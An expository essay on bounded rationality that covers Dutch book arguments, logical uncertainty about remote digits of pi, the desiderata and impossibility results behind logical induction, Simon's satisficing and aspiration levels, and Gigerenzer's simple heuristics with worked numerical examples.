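# Bounded rationality as a general theory, and what logical induction adds to it

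## Why is ideal rationality out of reach for a limited reasoner?

Bounded rationality is the study of what it means to believe and choose well with limited time, memory, information or computing power. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957 for a proposal he had made in 1955. Economists at the time worked with a model of the chooser called economic man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes him as having complete information about his options, foreseeing the consequences of each, and being able to solve whatever optimisation problem picks out the best one. Simon wanted to replace him with a chooser whose behaviour fits the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. Economists, psychologists, biologists, computer scientists and philosophers have since taken up the idea, often for different purposes.

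The ideal that Simon objected to covers both belief and choice. Both parts are simple to state, but the demand that puts them out of reach is easy to miss.

### Credences, bets and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (complete rejection) to 1 (certainty). Most people's credence that a fair coin will land heads is 1/2. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, the mathematician Good (1950) introduced the idea by saying that he believed more strongly that it would rain the next day than that the roof above him would collapse.

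On the Bayesian view, a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists three of these laws. Every credence lies between 0 and 1. A tautology, a statement true by its logical form alone ("it will rain or it will not"), has credence 1. If two statements cannot both be true, the credence that either is true equals the sum of their credences.

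Another law follows from these, and it matters more than the rest for what comes later: if A implies B, the credence in A cannot be higher than the credence in B. B can be true either with A or without A, and these cases exclude each other. The credence in B is therefore the credence in A plus the credence that B is true without A, which cannot be negative.

The best-known argument that beliefs should obey these laws is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the reasoner's own credences, that together lose the reasoner money whatever happens. The argument treats a credence as a price. Someone with credence 0.3 in a statement regards 30 cents as a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise.

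Suppose Anna has credence 0.5 that it will rain tomorrow morning but only 0.3 that it will rain tomorrow at all. A bookmaker sells her a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if it rains in the morning, and buys from her a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if it rains at any time tomorrow. These trades leave her 20 cents down. If it rains in the morning, the two payouts cancel, and if the day is dry, neither ticket pays, so in both cases she loses 20 cents. If it rains only in the afternoon, she owes $1 and collects nothing, so she loses $1.20. The bookmaker can guarantee her loss without forecasting the weather because her two prices are inconsistent.

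The part of the ideal that concerns choice adds utilities, numbers that measure how good each outcome is for the person choosing. The expected utility of an option is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes:

V = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

The ideal chooser takes the option with the highest expected utility. If utility is money, a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 euros or winning 20 has an expected utility of ½·(−10) + ½·20 = 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility drops to 0.

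John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this rule its standard defence in 1944. They proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet three conditions ranks those gambles by the expected value of some utility function. The conditions are that the person can rank any two gambles without the rankings forming a cycle, that no gamble is infinitely better than another, and that mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them. Good preferred to argue that over many independent trials the average gain almost certainly approaches the expected gain.

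### From 1 + 1 = 2 to a digit of pi

The laws of probability assume that a reasoner is logically omniscient, meaning that it already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the framework of that name, illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7. Suppose for the moment that the claim is true.

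A implies B when there is no possible case in which A holds and B fails. Pi's digits could not have been different, so if the digit is a 7, it is a 7 in every possible case, and "1 + 1 = 2" therefore implies "the digit is a 7". By the law about implication, a coherent reasoner's credence that the digit is a 7 must then be at least as high as its credence that 1 + 1 = 2, which is presumably 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to "the digit is not a 7", so the credence that it is a 7 must be 0. Either way, a credence of 1/10, which nearly everyone would give without a computer, breaks the laws.

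It also exposes its holder to a Dutch book, at least in theory. If the digit is a 7, someone who sells a ticket on it for 10 cents owes a dollar, and her loss was certain from the start because the digit could not have been anything else. But Anna's bookmaker only had to compare two of her prices, whereas this one has to compute the digit before he knows whether to buy or sell. We could therefore require only that a limited reasoner be safe from bookmakers who are also limited, which is roughly the condition Garrabrant and colleagues build on.

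The second law, as given above, covers only tautologies. A fact about pi is not a tautology in that narrow sense, so a reasoner could satisfy the law and still give the digit 1/10. Some authors rule this out by giving every logical truth credence 1. But no real reasoner can satisfy even the narrow version. The textbook way to check for a tautology is to draw up a truth table, with one row for each combination of true and false among the simple statements involved. Each additional statement doubles the number of rows, so a formula with 100 simple statements needs about 10^30 rows.

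Good described the problem in 1950, using the claim that the millionth figure of pi is a 7. He noted that it was natural "for betting purposes" to give this claim a probability of about 1/10, but his own theory, like most others, required the probability to be 1 or 0. The usual axiom gives two statements the same probability whenever they are equivalent. Good suggested doing so only once "you" have seen that they are equivalent. A set of beliefs that leads to a contradiction then becomes unreasonable only when someone finds the contradiction. Good thought this mattered in practice, since chess players and applied mathematicians constantly assume things they have not proved because they think them very likely. One example is assuming that a sequence has nearly reached its limit when its last three terms are close together.

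Good's repair permits the credence of 1/10, but it also permits 9/10. Like other proposals of its kind, it suspends the law about implication until someone has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues object that all such proposals leave open what the credence should be in the meantime.

In a 1967 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician Leonard Savage observed that a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that this would lead to paradox, but could not show it.

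Later replies to Savage tend to avoid the question. In 1983, Good proposed imagining an accomplice who knows the digit but describes it only incompletely. One can coherently be unsure what the accomplice knows, so the mathematics still works, but the uncertainty is now about a person instead of pi. Other philosophers keep omniscience as the standard and measure how far a set of credences falls short of it. If the measure is the size of the sure loss and the digit is in fact 7, a credence of 3/4 that it is 7 scores better than a credence of 1/10, but this is no use to someone who does not know the digit.

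### Two ways of not knowing

These cases all involve a kind of uncertainty that probability theory was not built to handle. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary uncertainty using the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. An observer knows exactly which program the computer runs but still does not know what it will output.

An observer may be unsure what a program will output because she does not know its input, which depends on a coin toss she did not see. Her uncertainty is then empirical. She cannot work out how the coin fell by thinking; she has to look, and Bayes' theorem then specifies how her credences should change. She may also know the input but not have worked out what the program does with it. The program might, for example, compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. She then needs no further observation and can settle the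 question by calculation, given enough paper. This kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty, because it concerns a fact that follows from what she knows but that she has not worked out.

Most real uncertainty mixes the two kinds. Purely logical uncertainty does occur in mathematics, where credences respond to something like evidence. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. When Yitang Zhang proved a weaker result, that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their credence in the conjecture. The question of how much to raise it does not arise for a logically omniscient reasoner, who would have had credence 1 or 0 from the start.

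### A bet on a remote digit

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) poses the problem as an agent's choice between two options. One pays the 10^100-th binary digit of pi, which is either 0 or 1. The other pays 0.6 for certain.

Under Bayesian decision theory, the reasoner should compute the digit, then take the first option if it is a 1 and the 0.6 if it is a 0. This is indisputably the best choice, but nobody can follow the advice because they lack a resource it requires.

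A limited reasoner can have all the information that determines an answer and still lack the memory, computing power or time to work it out. For example, a definition of pi fits on one line and fixes every digit, including the 10^100th binary digit. A table of all the digits up to that one would need 10^100 entries, and the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. A machine can compute a remote binary digit without storing all the earlier ones, but it is still limited by how many steps it performs each second and how long it can run. Up to a point, more speed can make up for less time, since a machine twice as fast needs half as long. But at 10^18 steps a second, 10^100 steps take 10^82 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

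Computer scientists usually call a computation feasible if an algorithm can do it in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps needed on an input of n symbols stays below a constant times a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For an input of 100 symbols, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million of them, while a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10^30. No known method for settling the digit bet runs in polynomial time. Writing down the number 10^100 takes only 101 symbols, but the work of finding the digit grows with the number itself rather than with how many symbols it takes to write.

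Even unlimited computing power would not make ideal rationality achievable in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1995 result by Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte that the policy of disbelieving any claim logically inconsistent with the evidence is unworkable for agents who are not already omniscient, even if they have unlimited computational resources.

It seems right for the agent to take the 0.6. If it can do no better than chance at guessing the digit, the first option is worth only about 0.5 to it. Consider a long run of similar bets on different remote digits. If half the digits are ones, an omniscient agent collects 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half, or 0.8 on average. An agent that always takes the sure payment gets 0.6, and one that always bets on the digit gets 0.5. The agent that takes the sure payment falls 0.2 short because it isn't omniscient, so it makes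 little sense to blame it for the shortfall.

It is hard to explain why this choice is right. The argument for the 0.6 relied on a credence of 1/2 in the digit, which the laws of probability rule out. It also assumed that the digit is hard to guess, but Oesterheld and colleagues know of no result that settles whether one can guess the n-th digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps. Their own theory is about what an agent should learn to do over a long series of bets, not about any single bet.

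### Describing, advising, designing

People who study limited reasoners may want to describe them, to say what they ought to do, or to design them, and judging a claim made for one purpose by the standards of another causes confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses arithmetic as a comparison. A psychologist can describe how children add, including their mistakes. Those mistakes are no evidence against the axioms of arithmetic, which set the standard of correctness. A good lesson plan is consistent with the axioms but also depends on what children of a certain age can manage. "Ought" therefore covers both a standard for judging performance and advice that a particular reasoner can follow. In their early writings, Simon and Good kept expected utility as the standard but objected to it as advice because it takes so much time and effort to apply.

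The subject has also long included the design of reasoning machines. I. J. Good, who thanked Alan Turing for reading his first draft, remarked that an electronic reasoning machine would need something like Rudolf Carnap's theory, which derives probabilities explicitly from the structure of a language. A machine needs a rule for every case because it can't fall back on judgment, as a person can, when a theory gives no answer.

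The three aims lead to different work on the digit bet. A psychologist would offer the bet to volunteers and count how many take the 0.6. A philosopher would ask whether those who take it are right, and by what standard, given that an omniscient agent might choose otherwise. An engineer needs a procedure that takes the 0.6 without first trying to compute the digit, but does compute it when the bet is on the tenth digit.

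## What would a general theory of bounded rationality have to explain?

The digit bet is a single problem with one unknown fact and a safe option. A general theory would also have to cover a chess player with five minutes left on her clock, a mathematician choosing which conjecture to work on next, and a program that has to deal with other programs as capable as itself.

Researchers have not agreed on what such a theory must contain. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that it is unclear what would count as a solution even to the narrower problem of logical uncertainty. Researchers therefore tend to list properties that a good reasoner intuitively ought to have, then check which of them are compatible. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 such properties, which they call desiderata. The six requirements below regroup their list and add demands from work on choice and computation. Each requirement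 draws on earlier work, but the grouping is new, and other groupings would also be reasonable.

### Six requirements

First, a theory has to specify what credences to have about facts that the reasoner has not yet computed, which 11 of the 17 desiderata concern. Suppose nobody has yet run a certain program on the input 7. Long before a reasoner can run the program, it can see that the program won't return both 0 and 1, so its credences in those two outputs should already add up to no more than 1. Its credences should also be calibrated, so that about 30% of the claims to which it gives credence 0.3 turn out true.

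A less obvious requirement is to explain how old evidence can support a new theory. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit well before general relativity explained it, and they then counted it in the theory's favour. An ideal Bayesian has every hypothesis in mind from the start, so it would have taken the anomaly into account long before. A limited reasoner can't count evidence in a theory's favour until it has thought of the theory.

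A reasoner also has to decide what to think about and when to stop. A driver who spends an hour finding a route that saves her ten minutes has lost fifty minutes overall. Savage was asking for an account of such cases when he asked whether probability theory could allow for the time and effort that thinking takes. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up his question and called the problem about the remote digit of pi "entirely general". Garrabrant and colleagues require a reasoner to direct its effort at claims that bear on a decision, and to stop once the right decision is clear.

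Good credences are not enough to choose an act. A reasoner also has to work out what would happen if it took each option, and this is hard to make precise. Suppose a navigation program is choosing between a motorway and a coast road. The program is deterministic, so its code and input already fix its answer, say the motorway. To consider what would happen if it answered "coast road", it has to suppose something that contradicts its code and input. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the coast road takes two minutes and that it takes two years.

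Mathematicians answer such questions without much trouble. When asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, they say that there would be non-modular elliptic curves, which the proof of the theorem rules out, rather than saying that everything would follow. A theory of choice must explain why the first answer is better.

The trouble gets worse when a reasoner's surroundings contain predictions of the reasoner itself. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. An agent can take either 1/2 for certain or a box. The box contains 1 if the agent's program chooses the 1/2 on this problem, and nothing otherwise. A logically omniscient agent knows what it will choose. If it will take the 1/2, it knows that the box contains 1 and is the better option. If it will take the box, it knows that the box is empty and the 1/2 is better. So no deterministic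 agent can be omniscient about this problem and also choose the better option.

A reasoner faces similar problems when it has to predict others of equal ability. If two programs each try to predict the other by running it, each run starts another and neither program finishes. A theory has to explain how a reasoner can form beliefs about itself and its equals without simulating them in full. It should also explain self-trust, which is a reasoner's expectation that its later beliefs about a hard problem will be more accurate than its current ones. Logicians showed in the 1930s that a formal proof system cannot have strong forms of this self-trust, but human mathematicians seem to manage it fairly well.

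So far nothing has tied the theory to a particular amount of time or memory. An engineer would want to know what a reasoner is guaranteed to achieve with given finite resources, and what no reasoner could achieve with them. Computer science has such results for narrow tasks. No method that works by comparing pairs of items can guarantee to sort 1,000 items in fewer than 8,530 comparisons. Merge sort, a standard method, never needs more than 8,977, so no other comparison method can do much better in the worst case.

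The known limits on reasoning in general are much coarser. Oesterheld and colleagues judge an agent against a set of rival methods. They prove that, except in trivial cases, an agent that meets their standard against every method computable within a given time bound cannot itself run within that bound, although it can run within a slightly looser one. AIXI is a theoretical agent designed to show how one might act with infinite computing power. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter prove that no finite computation can approximate AIXI if it must be exactly optimal, but that one can if it may fall short of the optimum by a small fixed margin.

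Limits can also help decide which norms make sense. Philosophers disagree about whether the rule for adding the credences of mutually exclusive statements should cover infinitely many statements or only finitely many. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* proves that, on a broad class of spaces, no computable probability measure obeys only the finite version. The paper concludes that the infinite version is the right norm for bounded agents.

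Finally, a general theory should apply to people, firms and machines, and it should predict which problems a given reasoner will find too hard. Without such predictions, it is hard to tell what a reasoner wants from its behavior. An onlooker may suspect that a grandmaster who overlooks a checkmate in one move meant to lose, but she learns nothing about his wishes if he overlooks a checkmate in twelve. A machine that tries to learn people's preferences by observing them has to make the same distinction, or it will take their mistakes for goals.

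A theory that put numbers on such limits would have other uses. A person supervising an AI system needs a lower bound on what she can notice and an upper bound on what the system can do. A person defending a computer network would like to know the most that attackers could achieve with a given amount of computing power. The 17 desiderata describe how a good reasoner should think, so they don't provide bounds on how well a particular reasoner will do.

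### Demands that conflict

Some of these requirements conflict only because they compete for resources. A reasoner that spends time making its credences consistent has less time for the decision in front of it, and a faster machine eases this conflict. Other requirements contradict each other, so no machine can meet them all.

The best-known case involves a principle that the logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A reasoner that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on without finding an exception should presumably grow more confident in the conjecture. Gaifman inductivity is the demand that its credence approach 1 as the cases it has seen approach all the cases. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) gives the condition for a fixed set of credences P as:

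P(for all x, φ(x)) = inf P(φ(t₁) and φ(t₂) and … and φ(tₙ))

Here φ(x) is a statement about x, and "inf" is the greatest lower bound over all finite lists of instances t₁, …, tₙ. The credence in the generalisation is the limit of the credence in a conjunction of its instances as more instances are added. If every such conjunction has credence 1, so does the generalisation.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no method can be computable, coherent in the limit and Gaifman inductive at once. Coherence in the limit means that as the reasoner thinks forever, its credences settle at values that obey the laws of probability.

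To see where the clash comes from, we can take any computable method for assigning credences and write a program that runs it day after day. It tracks the method's credence in the claim "this program prints infinitely many stars". (Programs can refer to their own code, so the claim is legitimate.) The program prints its first star when that credence drops below 1/2, its second when it drops below 1/3, its third when it drops below 1/4, and so on.

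Suppose the credence settles at a positive value, say 0.2. It then drops below only finitely many of the thresholds, so the program eventually prints its last star. After that, no step prints a star, and the reasoner keeps confirming this. The reasoner becomes certain, by Gaifman inductivity, that no more stars will appear. Its credence in infinitely many stars must then go to 0 by coherence, which contradicts the assumption.

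So the credence must settle at 0. But then it drops below every threshold, and the program prints stars for ever. The claim "for every k, the program prints a k-th star" is therefore true, but the reasoner has become certain that it is false, despite confirming one instance after another.

The first half of this argument uses inductivity only for the simplest generalisations, those in which a finite calculation can check each instance. Logicians call these Π₁ statements, and Goldbach's conjecture is one. "This program prints infinitely many stars" is a Π₂ statement, which is one level more complex. It means that for every number k, there is a step at which the program prints the k-th star. The twin prime conjecture, that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes, has the same form.

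In 2013, after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a result that is stronger because it assumes much less than full coherence. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), a computable reasoner that converges to certainty about true Π₁ statements and has some plausible coherence properties must end up with arbitrarily low credences in some short, true Π₂ statements. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that a computable method with even very weak coherence cannot be both Gaifman inductive and non-dogmatic. A non-dogmatic reasoner's credence never gets stuck at 0 or 1 on a statement that nobody has proved or disproved.

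Results like these hold because a computable reasoner is a program, so another program can run it and do the opposite of what it expects. Some of that other program's behaviour then depends on what the reasoner believes about it, whatever those beliefs turn out to be in the long run.

One of the demands has to go, and a theory for real reasoners must keep computability. Garrabrant and colleagues give up Gaifman inductivity. This is a smaller loss than it might seem. The usual axioms of arithmetic are also true of structures that contain extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a generalisation can hold for every ordinary number but fail for one of the extra elements. A reasoner that learns only from theorems can't rule these structures out, so it has some reason not to be certain of the generalisation. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) supports this reading by proving that Gaifman's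 condition follows from the other laws of probability if we assume a fixed domain of objects.

Some apparent conflicts can be resolved. Suppose a reasoner updates by Bayes' theorem each time someone proves that A implies B. The proof rules out the case in which A is true and B is false, so it tends to lower the credence in A and raise the credence in B. If A and B are independent and both start at 1/2, A falls to 1/3 and B rises to 2/3. If A turns out to imply ten independent statements, each with credence 1/2, the credence in A falls to 1/1025. Someone who chooses which true implications to prove can push the reasoner's credence about as low as they like, and similar choices can push it up. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that this can happen to a wide class of reasoners. But *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's set of starting credences and his way of updating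 them. Nobody can manipulate these credences in this way, and they still become coherent in the limit. The earlier result depended on exactly what the reasoner treats as evidence.

### Ten hours on a particular computer

Even a consistent set of requirements might be impossible to meet. Oesterheld and colleagues state that there cannot be a theory that specifies the best way to spend a given amount of computing, say ten hours on a particular machine, whatever the problem. They say the same of a theory that specifies the odds at which to bet a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture.

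They don't prove this, but the difficulty is easy to see for a single question. The best program for finding out whether Goldbach's conjecture is true is a single line that prints the right answer. One candidate prints "true" and the other prints "false", and nobody can tell which is better without settling the conjecture. So a best use of the ten hours exists, but it is useless as advice. If the theory must instead give advice that the reasoner can work out for itself, working it out takes some of the ten hours, and on a hard problem it might take all of them.

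Asking for the method that does best on average over many problems removes the trivial one-line answers, but the result then depends on which problems the reasoner faces and how often. A method that is excellent at chess endings may be hopeless at planning delivery routes, and no theory of rationality can determine how many of each the reasoner will face.

Oesterheld and colleagues have a more modest aim. Their agent faces a long sequence of decisions and must learn to choose well in the limit, judged against a set of methods chosen in advance. The set might contain every computable method, every neural network with three layers or every program of up to 8 megabytes. If no method in the set can predict remote binary digits of pi better than chance, the agent must eventually treat a bet on such a digit as an even bet.

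This aim is achievable but weak. An agent could badly misjudge its first million bets and still satisfy the requirement, provided it improves later. Someone who has only ten hours gets no guarantee from it. The aim therefore does almost nothing to meet the demand for guarantees at finite resources.

### One theory or a family?

The best evidence for a single theory is that the desiderata, which people assembled over centuries from separate intuitions, have a good deal of common structure. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to meet only two of the 17, which were that it be computable and that nobody be able to run a Dutch book against it in practice. They then proved that ten others follow, including calibration and self-trust, though several hold only in the limit or with errors that may shrink very slowly.

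So far, that unity covers only belief. The algorithm does not choose what to think about. Oesterheld and colleagues' standard does cover choice, but they leave open whether one could modify it to imply coherent credences as well.

A single theory can take the machine, the problems and how much delay matters as inputs. This weakens the more basic objection that good reasoning depends on all three. Expected utility theory is general even though it doesn't specify what to want. A general theory of bounded rationality might likewise take a resource limit and a set of rival methods, and return a standard that a reasoner within the limit, or just above it, can meet. This approach seems plausible for belief, choice and reasoning about oneself.

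There is little reason to expect one theorem to give guarantees at finite resources for every kind of problem. The bound for sorting 1,000 items, for example, has no bearing on chess. A general theory is more likely to resemble the study of algorithms, where people share definitions and methods of proof but need separate results for each kind of problem. Predictions about people also require facts about human memory and attention, which only experiments can supply.

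A family of theories with a common form therefore seems more realistic than a single theory. The incompatibility results also support this, since they leave more than one reasonable choice about which demand to drop. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but has no proof, a reasoner built on one such theory might become certain of it after checking enough cases, while a reasoner built on another might stay uncertain forever, and neither would be mistaken by its own standard.

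## Can simple rules do better than trying to find the best option?

In Simon's own theory, a decision maker chooses an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Someone selling a house might decide, for example, that $15,000 is an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon called this satisficing. The standard set in advance is an aspiration level, an idea he took from psychologists such as Kurt Lewin.

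### Good enough

In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon saw no evidence that people do the computations expected of economic man when a choice is at all complicated. He proposed a procedure that sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. The chooser picks out some satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an option that can lead only to those. If she examines options one at a time, she takes the first that meets this condition.

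Simon used chess to show how much work satisficing can save. Eight moves by each player can unfold in about 10^24 ways. A satisficing player looks for a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, checks the opponent's replies, and drops the move if one of them spoils it. When Simon tried this on two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each, by his own rough estimate. The saving depends on the game, because the method only works if the player can recognise a fair share of the winning positions as won.

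A seller who is content with $16,000 for her house would still prefer $25,000. Simon responded to this objection by pointing out that offers often arrive one at a time and the seller must answer each before she sees the next, so she never has both to choose from.

Satisficing also works when goals have no common measure. A person comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets all three, without deciding how much salary she would give up for a better climate.

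There may be no such job, or there may be dozens. Simon therefore let the aspiration level rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. A chooser who finds nothing can also widen her search instead of lowering her standards, and Simon thought more persistent organisms would do this more. He gave friends and students a problem about a hot-dog stand in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, at odds nobody could compute. They were extremely reluctant to choose from the given options and tried to invent safer ones.

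### What is the right aspiration level?

Suppose a seller gets offers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each offer costs her 0.02 in time and advertising. She can't go back to an offer she has refused. If she accepts anything above a level a, a fraction 1 − a of the offers will qualify, so she needs 1/(1 − a) offers on average. The one she accepts lies, on average, halfway between a and 1. Her average gain after costs is therefore:

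net gain = (1 + a)/2 − 0.02/(1 − a)

| Aspiration level | Average number of offers | Average price | Average search cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |

The seller loses more here by aiming too high than by aiming too low. For a cost of c per offer, the best level is 1 − √(2c), which is 0.8 when c is 0.02. Her net gain at that level is also 0.8, because she should be indifferent between accepting an offer of exactly 0.8 and waiting for the next one. Simon derived the same condition in his appendix for a seller who faces a different spread of offers each day. Her best acceptance price today equals what she can expect to get if she refuses today's offers and sets her later prices optimally.

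But the formula works only because we know how the offers are distributed. A seller who can calculate 0.8 is still solving an optimisation problem that includes the cost of looking. The economist George Stigler built an influential theory of search on this idea in 1961, using the example of buying a second-hand car. The buyer keeps looking until the cost of another look equals what he expects to gain from it. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) complained that Stigler had poured search theory back into "the old bottle of classical utility maximization".

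Simon accepted the mathematics but replied that people generally don't know the costs and gains the calculation requires, and that estimating them can be harder than the original choice. He had seen this in Milwaukee in 1934–35, when two agencies ran the city's playgrounds together. Their heads seemed to agree on the programme's aims but kept quarrelling over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have shifted money from one to the other until an extra dollar did equal good in both. They couldn't, because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either.

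Simon described a house seller with "a more bumbling kind of rationality". She sets her first price quite high and adjusts it as offers come in, without calculating any probabilities.

In the example, such a seller nets 0.76 if she starts at 0.95 and lowers her level by 0.05 after each refusal. That is only 0.04 less than the best possible, and she needs about 5.3 offers on average. If she lowers her level by just 0.01 each time, she still nets 0.75. Her starting level matters more. If she starts at 0.5 and lowers it in steps of 0.05, she nets 0.69.

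The bumbling seller does better than the optimiser when the optimiser has the wrong information. Suppose offers run only from 0 to 0.8. An optimiser who assumed they ran up to 1, and so fixed her level at 0.8, never sells and pays 0.02 for every offer she turns down. The bumbling seller, who starts at 0.95 and comes down in steps of 0.05, nets about 0.51. Someone who knew the true distribution would net 0.62. So in this example, adjusting loses the seller little when the optimiser's assumptions are right, and lets her sell when they are wrong.

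### Surroundings that do some of the work

Simon's 1955 paper was mainly about the chooser. The sequel he promised, about the environment, appeared in 1956. In *Models of Environment*, Miłkowski (2016) calls the structure of the environment one of the most important factors in Simon's account of bounded rationality.

Suppose an animal needs only food and can go 100 moves without eating. It wanders at random until it sees food, then walks over and eats it. If each move has a 1 in 10 chance of bringing food into view, the chance of 100 moves in a row without seeing food is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, so the animal needs no map or plan. If the chance per move is 1 in 100, it has a 37% chance of starving before its next meal. So we can't call this rule good or bad without knowing where the animal lives.

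Simon later made a related point using the example of an ant that uses its surroundings to navigate more easily. An observer who ignored the surroundings would credit the ant with more intelligence than it has. Miłkowski adds that the ant's internal machinery still matters in Simon's account, because it stays the same wherever the ant goes and limits how the ant can adapt.

### Why a cruder rule can predict better

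The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues turned this idea into a research programme on ecological rationality, their term for the fit between a rule and its environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that where plants are full of insects but few are flying, a bird that picks insects off leaves does better than one that catches them in the air.

Gigerenzer's group studies fast-and-frugal heuristics, which are rules that use little information and little calculation. One of them, take-the-best, is a way to choose between two options based on a single clue. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person ranks clues, such as whether a city is a capital or has a university, from most to least reliable. She goes down the list until a clue favours one city, then picks that city and ignores the remaining clues, even if they all favour the other.

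Tallying uses all the clues but treats them as equally important:

1. Choose the clues that seem relevant.
2. Decide for each clue whether it counts for or against.
3. Add 1 for each clue in favour and subtract 1 for each clue against.
4. Pick the option with the higher total.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes tried a rule almost as simple on marriages in 1979, subtracting how often a couple fought from how often they made love. Only two of the 30 couples who rated themselves happily married fought more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. Predicting happiness from whether the result was positive or negative would have been right for 40 of the 42 couples, and other laboratories found the same pattern. But the sample was small, and these figures don't compare the rule with a more elaborate one.

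In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared tallying with linear regression, a more elaborate model that chooses the weight of each clue to minimise the squared error on the cases used to fit it. They then tested how well each predicted new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that tallying beat regression when the samples were small.

It seems odd that ignoring the differences between clues could help. The usual explanation divides a model's average squared error on new cases into three parts:

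average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a model's predictions are off on average, across the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the variation in outcomes that no model can predict. Tallying has some bias because real clues are rarely equally important, but it has no variance from estimating weights because it doesn't estimate any. Regression has little or no bias if the outcome really is a weighted sum of the clues, but its variance can be large because a small sample gives unreliable weights.

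Suppose a college predicts final marks from two entrance tests. The scores on each test have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, they follow a normal distribution, and the tests are independent of each other. The true relation, which the college doesn't know, is:

mark = 1.2 × (test A) + 0.8 × (test B) + chance

where chance has a variance of 1 and marks are counted from the average. Tallying gives both tests a weight of 1. Each weight is off by 0.2, which adds 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 to the average squared error, however many past students the college has records for. Regression gets the weights right on average, but its sampling errors add 2/(n − 3) when there are n past students. That is 0.29 for 10 students, 0.08 for 28 and 0.02 for 103. So the cruder rule predicts better with fewer than 28 students, and regression predicts better with more.

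A statistician could object that plain regression is a weak comparison. With 10 students, a blend of 78% tallying and 22% regression adds only 0.0625 to the error, less than either method alone. This is a fair objection to the claim that ignoring information is good in itself, since the blend uses more information than tallying. But the right proportions depend on how unequal the true weights are, which the college doesn't know. It can try to estimate the proportions from the same 10 students, but that takes more computation and the estimate may be poor. The seller had the same difficulty when the best aspiration level depended on a distribution she hadn't seen.

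A more serious criticism is that somebody has to choose the rule. Lichtenberg and Simsek compared simple rules on standard data sets in 2016. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, no single rule predicted well on all of them, although almost every data set had a simple rule that predicted it well. If finding the right rule means testing all the candidates in each new environment, choosing a rule takes the work that using it was supposed to save.

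Part of that work is often already done. Dawes stressed that people are good at choosing clues and knowing whether each counts for or against an outcome, even when they are poor at combining them. A person who knows that fighting is bad for a marriage has most of what Dawes's rule requires. So some of the rule's success is due to the person who set it up, and tallying can do badly in a field where nobody knows which clues matter. For the rest of the work, a reasoner can keep several rules, record how each one does, and use the one with the best record. This works best when the environment stays stable long enough for past results to predict future ones. Resource-rational analysis instead tries to derive good rules from the time and effort that computing takes.

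### A bar that nobody can predict

The environment keeps changing when it consists of other people doing the same thing. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, studied such a case, based on the El Farol bar in Santa Fe. Each week 100 people decide whether to go, without talking to each other beforehand and knowing only how many came in past weeks. The evening is pleasant if fewer than 60 turn up, so each person goes if she expects fewer than 60 and stays at home if she expects more.

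There is no correct way to forecast attendance here. If everyone used the same method, its forecast would be wrong, because all 100 people would go when it predicted a quiet night and none would go when it predicted a crowd. A perfectly logical person can't work out attendance, because it depends on everyone else's forecasts, and they have the same problem.

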